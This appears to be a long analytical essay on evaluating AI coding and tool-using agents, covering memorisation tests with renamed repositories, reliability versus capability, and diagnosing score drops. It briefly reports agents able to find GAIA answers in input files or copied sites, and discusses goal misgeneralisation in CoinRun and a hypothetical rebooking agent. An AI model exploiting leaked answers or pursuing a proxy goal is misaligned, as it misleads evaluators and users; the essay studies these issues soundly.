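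In the disguised repository, the folder `django/db/models/fields` had become `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries`, and the method's name followed the pattern `render_FOO_label`. The agent listed the Python files and searched the code and tests before it found the right place. It then read configuration files and reproduced the bug to check that it was right. It took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same patch. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and the increase in actions is far above the average for any model.

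Questions about code show the same pattern. On 144 questions about three other projects, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek's score hardly changed, from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model took 43% more actions.

An agent may open more files after a repository is changed because it can no longer rely on memory or because the task has become harder. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made SWE-bench Verified repositories harder to navigate by routing imports through a chain of four intermediate files, adding fake files that resembled the right one, and moving constants into separate data files. Across eight models, the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2 and success fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Any programmer would have had to read more files in these repositories. SchrodingerRepo adds no files, but an agent may have to open a file whose name doesn't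 show what it contains, and so might a person who had never seen the project.

### The same disguise on newer tasks

To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues used a control described earlier and disguised held-out tasks in the same way. They took 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini was released, so the model could not have memorised them. It solved 17.27% of them in their original form and 17.27% in disguise. If unfamiliar names made bugs harder to fix for any agent, success should have fallen here too. They conclude that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from removing familiar cues, not from added difficulty.

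The evidence for this is thin, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). The control can rule out a drop of 11.2 points, the same as on SWE-bench Verified, because the model would then have lost about 12 of its 19 successes. But a model that solves few tasks has fewer successes to lose. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 76% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and if it had kept the same share on the new tasks, it would have lost only four or five. With the same odds ratio, it would have lost about six.

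Whether such a small loss could have gone unnoticed depends on which tasks the model solved with the familiar names removed. If they were the same 19 it solved with the names intact, the evidence against a proportional drop is fairly strong. With a 24% chance of losing each success, the probability of keeping all 19 is about half a percent. But the total would also be 19 if the model failed five of those tasks and solved five it had previously failed. Chance alone could then easily move the total by three tasks in either direction, so it could hide a true loss of four or five.

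The amount of work is better evidence because it is averaged over all 110 tasks, not just the 19 successes. Disguising the tasks made GPT-5.4-mini take only 8% more actions on the new tasks, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified. Its input tokens rose by 22% on the new tasks and 255% on SWE-bench Verified. The extra work was greatest in popular, long-established repositories, which models are more likely to have seen in training. But these repositories may also be larger, so an agent without helpful names could have more places to search.

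A new task can still come from a familiar project. A model trained in 2025 cannot remember the repair for a Django bug reported in 2026, but it can know Django's folders and classes very well. Disguising Django and giving an agent only new Django issues would help separate memory of particular repairs from familiarity with the project. The issues would also have to stay new. The 110 tasks were new to GPT-5.4-mini, but later models may have trained on them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, although its probes had already found some leaked tasks in Pro. OpenAI has since reported that the success rate of frontier models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of this rise came from greater skill.

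*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with Java bugs, replacing function and variable names with synonyms and making small changes to the code's structure. The models received the faulty function and proposed a repair without exploring the project, so they weren't agents. On Defects4J, an old and widely used collection, success rates fell for all seven models, by 4 to 16 points. On GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did slightly better after the changes, while GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by 8.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

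This comparison has the same weakness as the 19 solved tasks. The three models fixed only 37, 17 and 15 of the newer bugs. Their training data may have included some of the newer bugs, since it ran to about the end of the period when those bugs appeared. For each model, the researchers also kept only the bugs it had fixed at least once, and reused those runs as the baseline. This selection exaggerates the drops, though it affects both collections.

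For the four open models, they also measured how predictable each model found the original file, since high predictability is a common sign that a model has seen the text before. Success fell most on the most predictable files, as expected if memory had helped. For three of the models, however, the drop grew again on the least predictable files, where memory is an unlikely explanation.

### The cost of new names without any memory

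A more direct test is to control what a model has seen. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, did this with TLA+, a language in which engineers describe how a system should behave so that a program can check the design for errors. They split 111 tasks into two halves and trained one copy of a model on each half, along with other examples. Every task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other. The researchers replaced the original names with random ones and calculated

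loss due to memory = drop on seen tasks − drop on unseen tasks.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, renaming lowered success by about 8.2 points on seen tasks and 4.9 on unseen ones, so the loss due to memory was 3.3 points. For Gemma 4 31B, the drops were about 4.9 and 1.3 points, a difference of 3.6. The 95% intervals for both differences include zero. Qwen's drop on unseen tasks is statistically significant, so renaming can lower a score even when the model has no memory of the task. Random names such as `Octvcq` are probably harder to work with than `LedgerSuite`. These models wrote a single description instead of exploring a repository, so the effect may differ in size for coding agents.

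Renaming can also cause failures because the checking program in 78 of the TLA+ tasks looks for a name that the task description never mentions. A model can sometimes guess `TypeOK`, a common name in TLA+, but no model could guess its replacement, `Octvcq`. On the 90 tasks that the researchers could also judge by behaviour alone, doing so reduced Claude Opus 4.8's drop from 10.4 points to 3.1, with an interval from −0.9 to 7.3.

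SWE-bench Verified has some tests of this kind. OpenAI found that 35.5% of the tasks it audited have tests that require particular details of the repair. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, although the issue never mentions it. An agent in the original repository might remember this name or guess it from similar ones. In a disguised repository, it would probably choose a name that matches the new vocabulary, and SchrodingerRepo translates back only the replacements it has already used during the run. A correct repair could then fail because of the function's name. The audit found about 49 such tasks, and the four models may have failed most of them anyway, so these naming failures are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Reading the failed repairs on those tasks would show how much they contribute.

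### Names as information

An agent might do worse with new names even if memory and faulty tests played no part. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) describe code as conveying meaning through both its structure, which determines what the program does, and its names, which show readers what the program is for. When they removed the meaningful names from a Minesweeper program, GPT-4o no longer recognised the game and described the code line by line. Its score for summarising classes like this one fell from 87.3 to 58.7, but only from 73.4 to 70.1 for solutions to programming puzzles, which mostly use short names like `a` and `n` anyway.

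A program's names are a reasonable guide to its purpose, but relying on them to predict its output is harder to justify, because the output doesn't depend on them. Yet in one experiment, removing familiar names reduced accuracy at predicting outputs from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. The researchers suggest that names help models retrieve memorised patterns. Descriptive names may also make a long calculation easier to follow.

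Comparing models with people can help distinguish the two explanations. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of short functions in an earlier study.

| Who predicted the output | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
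| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

The two strongest models handled meaningless names well but lost 11 to 12 points with misleading ones, while the students as a whole lost only 2.5. In SchrodingerRepo, the name `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting, so some of the drop may come from misleading the agents and not from removing something they remembered. The students' results suggest that people would handle misleading names better, but the students worked on functions with fewer than 15 lines and didn't have to find the right file, which programmers in a large project also use names to do.

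Employers also value human programmers who know a project well. In *SkillForge*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), four of whom also worked on SchrodingerRepo, had agents practise on artificial bugs in a project and save what they learned about its code. With these notes, success on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.6 for GPT-5-mini. If an agent may study a project before starting work, it seems odd to count all knowledge of the project from training as cheating. Remembering the exact repair is different, because it doesn't help with the next bug.

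Django's maintainers work with the original names, so an agent's familiarity with them is a real benefit. A company with private code doesn't get that benefit, so GPT-5.4-mini's 46.8% on the original tasks probably overestimates how well it would do on the company's code. The 35.6% without familiar names may underestimate it, because the company's own names presumably describe what its code does. A test with new but accurate names, such as `RecordSelection` for `QuerySet`, would be closer to the company's situation. If GPT-5.4-mini recovered most of its lost successes on that test, the original drop would have come mainly from missing or misleading information; otherwise, familiarity with the old names would be a more likely explanation.

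## Are more capable models less sensitive?

The coding agents that struggled with unfamiliar names ran on models much weaker than the best of 2026. Researchers disagree about whether stronger models are less sensitive to such changes. If they are, sensitivity may be a temporary weakness, and developers could concentrate on capability alone.

### Is reliability a separate property?

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency between identical runs, robustness to changes, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They argue that all four are independent of raw capability, so a strong agent can be unreliable and a weak one can be dependable on the few tasks it can do. If so, developers would have to measure reliability and design for it directly, because more capable models wouldn't automatically be more reliable.

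In an appendix to their study, the researchers consider the opposing view that enough capability would make separate reliability tests redundant. A model that succeeds on every task is automatically consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence each time. The researchers reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to last, because new benchmarks get harder as models improve.

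The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing when an agent's task stays the same. Rebooking an airline's passengers doesn't get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark, so the agent's success rate can keep rising towards 100%. The airline needs to know whether the agent's sensitivity falls at the same time.

### Fifteen models over two years

The Princeton study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered the 165 questions of GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent ran every task five times. The study then tested each agent with five paraphrases of each instruction, tools that failed at random, and tools with different names and data formats.

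Accuracy rose sharply over the two years, while overall reliability rose only a little. Most models had near-perfect scores for tool faults and new formats, so they differed mainly in how they handled rewording, especially on GAIA, where Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists rewording scores from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, a slight misreading can send an agent into a completely different web search.

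The researchers publish their results on a dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026 it still listed the same 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it had no results for the strongest current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. According to the dashboard, agents in earlier versions of the GAIA test could find the answers, for example in an input file or on websites that had copied the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to these answers before producing the final results.

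### What the overall score combines

Overall reliability in this study is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether some of the measures are correlated, which would make the overall score count the same property twice. The dashboard has the figures needed to calculate how closely each part correlates with accuracy.

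| Score | Range across the 15 models | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.43 to 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.69 to 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Robustness, all changes | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Robustness, rewording only | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.12 |

More accurate models nearly always had higher overall reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two are independent. But part of this correlation comes from the formula for predictability. After each task, the agent states its confidence c, from 0 to 1, and the outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its score is

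predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)².

An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. If it becomes more accurate, that score rises even though the agent still can't tell its successes from its failures.

Robustness, the part that measures sensitivity, correlates only weakly with accuracy. With 15 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

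Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy also depends on how the gains are measured. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, has an average accuracy of 16.7% and an overall reliability of 0.69, while the model at the top of the dashboard has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy rose by 58 points and reliability by only 0.18, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. As a share of the possible improvement over Haiku, the gains are closer, at 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. Robustness had even less room to improve, because Haiku already scored 0.92.

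### How demanding were the changes?

The testing software probably explains much of the high fault tolerance scores. It gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but according to the published pseudocode, it then automatically retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. In a run with 20 calls, the agent would have about a two-in-three chance of encountering no faults.

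Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but rewording poorly. If the software followed the pseudocode, the explanation is that the agents encountered few technical failures.

The rewordings can also change how hard a question is. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase of it mentions both France and Paris, which makes the question easier by saving the agent two steps of reasoning. If other paraphrases are vaguer than the originals, part of the spread between models reflects how well they handle harder questions.

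The airline results also rest on very few tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a rewording score of 0.87. That score corresponds to a loss of 7.7 percentage points, equivalent to two of the 26 tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of only 20.5% on the same tasks but a perfect rewording score. Haiku may have solved only the easiest tasks, which rewording is probably least likely to affect. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both models can solve.

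On GAIA, Haiku's rewording score was the lowest of all 15 models, at 0.66. It had the best score on the other benchmark, so the score can't measure a fixed trait of the model. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and robustness rankings can change with the scaffold. Because the study caps its ratios, they don't show any gains from a modification.

### Agents under harsher conditions

*AgentPerturb* compared ten newer models under changes that caused larger losses. It ranked them by an independent index of general capability and by the share of their score they lost. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. On average, the top three on the capability index (Kimi-K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol) lost less than half as much as the others. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by only one point on the capability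 index, and one lost more than ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents. The order of the models on that benchmark was also almost unrelated to their order on Toolathlon.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compares ordinary tasks with versions that contain hazards in the agent's environment. The five models that scored best on the ordinary tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were present. They lost nearly twice as many points as the five weakest models, and the paper concludes that hazards reduce the performance of the strongest models most.

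This conclusion depends on measuring the loss by subtraction. In relative terms, the strongest models were not unusual. The top five kept half of their original success rate, and the 16 models could still solve, on average, 51% of their solved tasks when hazards were added. The ranking did change, with GPT-6 Astra rising from fifth on the ordinary tasks to first on the hazardous ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash falling from a tie for third to eighth.

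Bad luck in single runs can't explain these losses. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the ordinary tasks in one attempt but only 44% of the hazardous ones even with four attempts. The hazards may have made the tasks harder for anyone, so some of the losses may not count as sensitivity.

*CAVEAT* (2026) shows the clearest improvement with capability. Its agents shop in an environment designed to steer them away from the best purchase. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it in 11.7% of cases, and GPT-5.6-Sol made it in 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90.0%, but GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 50%. The models still did worse than on matched decisions without the steering.

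Resisting a sales trick is arguably a skill, so it isn't surprising that better models are more able to do it. Reading a date in a new format doesn't require that skill, so the results don't show that these models would also be less sensitive to harmless changes.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Most realistic agent tasks are too hard to show what happens to sensitivity as accuracy approaches 100%. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, uses questions that people find easy. It has 136 families of questions, each with an original prompt and three variants. In one family, the original shows coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. The variants show different text and ask about the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants.

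The models answer in a single turn without tools, so this doesn't test agents. One advantage is that no failure can come from a scaffold.

Kelly and colleagues gave every prompt to 18 models six times. The top five models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average score fell to 85.8% when a family of four prompts counted as correct only if all 16 answers, four for each prompt, were right. On this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 18 models, at 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest, at 18.6%.

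Nearly every model also solved nearly every family of four prompts at least once in 16 tries, which the researchers take as evidence that models rarely fail for lack of capability. But one right answer to any of the four prompts counts as solving the family, even if the model always fails the other three. About half of the shortfall in the stricter score comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and those failures look much more like missing capability than inconsistency.

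More reasoning mostly helped models answer more consistently on prompts they could already sometimes get right. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of answering a prompt correctly at least once in four tries, and a 90.7% chance of being right all four times. At its highest setting, the chance of at least one correct answer was still 97.9%, but the chance of four rose to 97.5%. Its score on whole families rose from 74.3% to 92.4%.

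The benefit of higher effort varied between models and kinds of question. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort on maths and symbol problems, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision problems. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score was about the same at both settings.

Most of the remaining errors are errors of vision. An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to misperceived images, most often because the model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. A second AI judge, from a different company, gave almost the same figure. Thinking for longer may not help a model that can't see which arrow points left.

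In a further 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Like robots that repeated a familiar task despite a new instruction, these models were too insensitive to a change that mattered.

### How small errors multiply

Gemini 4 Carbon scores 95.6% on a single try but only 80.5% on whole families, which looks like strong sensitivity to the variants. To check this, we can calculate what the family score would have been if the model's success on each variant were independent of its success on the others.

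| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt, all right | All 16 right if every try were independent | All 16 right if only the prompts were independent | All 16 right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 70% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 65% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 59% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 59% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
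| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 49% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

If Carbon had a 95.6% chance of success on every try, whatever the prompt, it would get 16 in a row right only about 49% of the time (0.956¹⁶ ≈ 0.49). It did much better than that, so it must fail repeatedly on certain prompts and nearly always solve the rest.

Carbon's difficult prompts seem to be only slightly concentrated in certain families. Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering one prompt correctly four times. If failing one prompt in a family always meant failing all four, its family score would also be 93.8%. If failures on the four prompts were unrelated, the score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The observed score of 80.5% is much closer to the second figure.

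Most of the gap therefore comes from compounding four small failure rates. Four unrelated questions would have produced a lower score. A fall from 95.6% to 80.5% is a problem for anyone who needs 16 correct answers in a row, but the fall alone doesn't show that small edits cause the model's errors.

### Sensitive models or difficult prompts?

For each of the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the prompt families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. The model may be sensitive, meaning it has the skill but fails to apply it in one version of the task, or that version may be harder.

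In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. On that variant, 78 of 108 answers were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 on the other three prompts combined. When models from three companies all fail on the same prompt, the most likely explanation is that something in it is difficult for models in general. In families where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most wrong answers accounted for 61% of them on average, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt.

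A variant might be harder for a model because of an extra object hidden behind another one, which a person would hardly notice, or it might be harder for people too. Nobody knows which, because people answered only the original prompts. The variants also aren't meaning-preserving modifications, since many have different pictures and right answers, even though they test the same skill.

On the originals that Kelly and colleagues kept, people were right 90.8% of the time in a single attempt. If they had that chance on every prompt and every try, and their errors were independent, they would give 16 right answers in a row only about 21% of the time. Human mistakes probably cluster on certain prompts too, so the real figure would be higher. No human family score exists, so we can't say whether Carbon's 80.5% is better or worse than a careful person would manage.

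The exam also overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers selected variants that earlier models had failed. None of those earlier models is among the 18 in the main results, and the 18 did about equally well on originals and variants. This selection therefore explains why family scores are lower than single-prompt scores only insofar as it made errors more common.

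### How much of each view holds up?

The exam results are the best evidence for the redundancy view. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra both had 96.8% accuracy on a single try, and their family scores were within 3 points of each other. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored much lower but were also close to each other, at about 84% on a single try and 45% and 42% on families.

On this test, a model's accuracy predicts its family score fairly well. One of the larger differences was between Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting and Gemini 3.6 Flash at a low one, which both had an accuracy of 81.3% but had family scores of 47.3% and 36.6%. Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could explain much of that difference.

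As models have become more accurate, their scores on families have also risen sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2% on a single try and 54.2% on families, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and 92.4%. If an airline's requests all resemble the ones it has tested, it has good reason to expect a more accurate model to be more dependable too.

A buyer can't judge a model's sensitivity from its accuracy score when the task changes go beyond what that score covers. The robot policy π0.5 succeeded on nearly 97% of the original LIBERO tasks but less than 1% of new tasks in the same scenes. The two DeepSeek models in *AgentPerturb* had nearly equal capability, but one lost much more performance than the other when the tasks changed.

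Robustness is therefore still worth measuring separately, but the claim that reliability as a whole is independent of capability does not hold. In Princeton's own figures, reliability and capability rise together, and the strongest link is between capability and a measure of predictability that partly captures accuracy.

There is little evidence that developers must train for reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues point out that calibration and safety have improved noticeably in recent models while consistency has not, and suggest that developers may have deliberately worked on the first two. They can't confirm this because the companies don't publish their training methods. Longer reasoning alone raised GPT-6.2 Astra's family score by 18 points, so at least some of the improvement doesn't require new training.

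A better test would give the strongest current agents tasks on which they succeed about equally often, then change those tasks in ways that people have confirmed don't make them harder. Capability would be a reasonable substitute for measuring sensitivity to those changes if every agent's success rate fell only slightly, but not if some agents' rates fell far more than others'.

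## What does high sensitivity reveal about generalisation?

When the airline's search tool started writing dates as 12 Mar 2027 instead of 2027-03-12, agent B's success rate fell from 80% to 45%. The airline wants to know what else B will get wrong. If the drop happened because a few lines of code in the scaffold couldn't read the new dates, B may cope well with every other change. But if B had never worked out which day a date refers to, it will probably make related mistakes on untested tasks.

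### Seven possible causes

A large drop has at least seven possible causes, and several can act at once.

| Possible cause | Results that point to it | Test that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nearly as many outcomes change when the agent repeats the original tasks | Run both versions many more times |
| Harder task | People and other agents also do worse on the variants | Have people attempt both versions, or train a similar agent on the variants |
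| Interface fault | Many runs fail at the same step, with an error message or an empty result | Run the same model in another scaffold |
| Failure to find information | The agent fails when it never opened a record it needed, and mostly succeeds when it did | Give it the record and change nothing else |
| Missing skill | The agent fails wherever the variant requires one particular operation | Test that operation on its own |
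| Memorised solution | The drop is large on old, public tasks and small on new ones | Make the same change to held-out tasks |
| Shortcut | The agent fails only where a familiar cue no longer matches the right action, and it follows the cue | Change the cue and nothing else |

Chance, difficulty and interface faults are fairly easy to check, and until a tester has ruled them out, a drop in score is weak evidence about what the model has learned. Memorised solutions and shortcuts are harder to tell apart. A memorised solution helps with only one task, while a shortcut works on any task where the cue it relies on still holds. For example, a coding agent that remembers the fix for an old Django bug gains nothing from it on a new bug, but a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle can win any number of ordinary games.

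### Diagnosing agent B

Suppose the airline runs each of the 100 bookings ten times in both date formats. B still averages 80% with the old format and 45% with the new one, so chance isn't the cause. The new format isn't harder either, because human clerks make no more mistakes with it and agent A's score barely changed. B probably isn't relying on memorised bookings, because it still completes 80% when the tester keeps the old format but asks for different dates. The logs show that B opened the right reservation and fare rules in nearly all of its failed runs.

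The logs do point to an interface fault. In many failed runs, the scaffold returned no flights even though the database listed several. The tester then runs B's model in A's scaffold, where it completes 81% of the original bookings and 67% of the changed ones. The drop shrinks from 35 points to 14, so B's scaffold caused roughly 21 points of the original drop. The tester has to rerun the original bookings too, because a better scaffold could raise both scores.

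That leaves 14 points. To check for a missing skill, the tester asks the model to rewrite 200 dates from the new format into the old one, and it gets them all right. But in the failed runs it often misjudges which of two dates comes first, for example when a passenger must travel before her ticket expires. The model has been sorting dates as text, which always gives the right order in the old format. In the new format, this puts 9 Mar 2027 after 12 Mar 2027, because text sorting compares one character at a time and 9 is greater than 1.

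Sorting dates as text is a shortcut, and the tester can check whether B uses it by comparing two sets of bookings in the new format. Text order matches calendar order in the first set (12 Mar and 15 Mar, for example) but not in the second (9 Mar and 12 Mar). If B completes 81% of the first set and only 50% of the second, the unfamiliar format can't explain the difference.

The scaffold's fault is not evidence about the model's competence, and an engineer could fix it in an afternoon. The shortcut matters more because B may make the same mistake wherever it sorts numbers as text, such as treating a $95 fare as more expensive than a $110 one. The airline should test fares next, even though the original drop did not involve them.

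Testers need the same care when interpreting improvements. In *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model played Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. After each game, the model wrote notes for later ones. On 1,756 fixed positions, the share of good moves rose from 8.0% without notes to between 9.2% and 10.3% with them. But without notes, about half of the model's moves were illegal because they landed on occupied points. When the researchers counted only legal moves, the share of good moves did not rise in any of 12 comparisons. The notes had helped the model follow the rules but not choose better moves. The researchers could tell because they compared moves with and without notes from the same positions. Testers can do the same with other agents by saving the environment just before a failure and restarting from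 there.

### A drop caused by search

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) traced a real difference in scores mainly to one cause. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, with identifying details removed. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, such as auditing a change of supplier. Each expert also chose the files an agent would need for each task, as benchmark designers usually do.

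The agents then attempted every task in two settings, one with only the files an expert had selected (typically nine) and one with every file an employee in that job could see (775 for some jobs). The request and the grading were the same in both. Three agents, built on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 192 runs, and each run was graded on several criteria.

| | Expert's selection | Full company |
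|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Passed after reading it | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Passed without reading it | 22% | 23% |

Agents that read the evidence did about equally well in both settings, and so did those that didn't. The main difference was how often they found it. Hua and Lian calculated what the agents would have scored in the full company if they had found the evidence as often as they did in the experts' selections:

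0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23.2% ≈ 78.4%.

This is slightly above their score with the experts' selections, so the difference in search is large enough to account for the whole drop.

However, this calculation doesn't prove that the extra files did no other harm. The agents may have found the evidence mainly for the easier criteria, which would raise their pass rate after finding it. Suppose half of the criteria are easy, and an agent always finds the evidence for them and passes 95%. On the hard half, it finds the evidence 80% of the time in the small selection and then passes 70%. In the full company, it finds the evidence only 50% of the time and then passes 60%, because the other files confuse it. Its overall pass rates after finding the evidence would be 84% and 83%, which show almost no sign of the confusion. Hua and Lian call these pass rates descriptive for this kind of reason. A stronger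 test would leave all the files in place but tell the agent which ones to read.

The results also vary by agent and task. With records selected by an expert, GPT-5.6 Sol found the evidence 22.3 points more often, but the share of criteria it passed rose by only 6.9 points. For Grok, the gains were 17.5 and 12.8 points. In one task, defending a validation, agents found the evidence equally often in both settings, but the share of criteria they passed was 13 points lower with the experts' selections, possibly because the experts had left out records that helped to interpret the evidence. The overall drop of 8.7 points has a wide 95% interval, from 1.0 to 15.6, because there were only eight tasks.

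Switching from one expert's selection of files to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average. Hua and Lian attribute this to differences in the experts' judgement, but chance probably explains part of it too, because the largest change, 13.3 points, was on a shelf-life assessment for which both experts had chosen the same seven files.

Searching hundreds of files is also more work for anyone. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task's technical difficulty from how hard it is to get what the task requires inside an organisation. Working out employees' service dates after a merger is simple for someone who has the right documents, but much harder if the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and an outside consultant. The full company in *WorkWorlds* was harder in this second way. Nobody measured how much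 an experienced employee's score would have fallen, so the drop is good evidence of where the agents failed, but not evidence that they were unusually sensitive.

### Lost ability or a different goal

An agent can also fail a modified task even though its skills are intact. In the computer game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

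The researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent acts capably in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the intended one. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing useful.

Since the only reward is for the coin, both kinds of failure lower the score. Suppose one agent collects the coin in 60% of levels and runs past it in the rest, while another heads for the coin every time but monsters kill it in 40% of levels. Both get the same score, although the first has the wrong goal and the second lacks skill. The score can also make an agent look as if it is trying to get the coin when it isn't. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a simple baseline collected the coin in 55.5% of levels, and an agent trained in the usual way did only 3.6 percentage points better. The study suggests that the trained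 agent's advantage may come just from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

To tell the two kinds of failure apart, a tester needs to look at what the agent did. In a small grid, Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square, and how likely if it had no goal. The resulting probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 99.99% for one that walked to where the goal used to be, and 6.7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. In CoinRun, a tester can instead count how often the agent reaches the end without the coin and how often it dies or gets stuck.

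Finding that an agent has the wrong goal doesn't identify the goal it has. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the right or to look for the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so running to the right is the better description of its goal.

In some tests it isn't even clear that the agent made a mistake. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so a tester who marks the gem as wrong is adding a rule the agent had no way to learn. The same is arguably true of the coin. A person would probably guess that a coin is worth more than the end of a level, but only because people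 already know what coins are for.

Whether a failure comes from limited capability or from goal misgeneralisation affects how to fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving an agent's understanding of its environment should reduce capability failures, but could make goal misgeneralisation worse by helping the agent pursue the wrong goal. For example, suppose the cheapest flight was always the right one in a rebooking agent's training. When a passenger asks for a more expensive morning flight, the agent reads the fare rules and uses its tools correctly, but books the cheap evening flight. With a better search tool, it would find the cheapest flight more reliably and so make this mistake more often.

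### From small changes to new tasks

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. The examples here apply them to an airline's agent.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | New cases of a known kind of task, given many similar examples | New passengers and new ways to phrase a request |
| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its developers didn't foresee | Any customer's problem, including a sudden strike |
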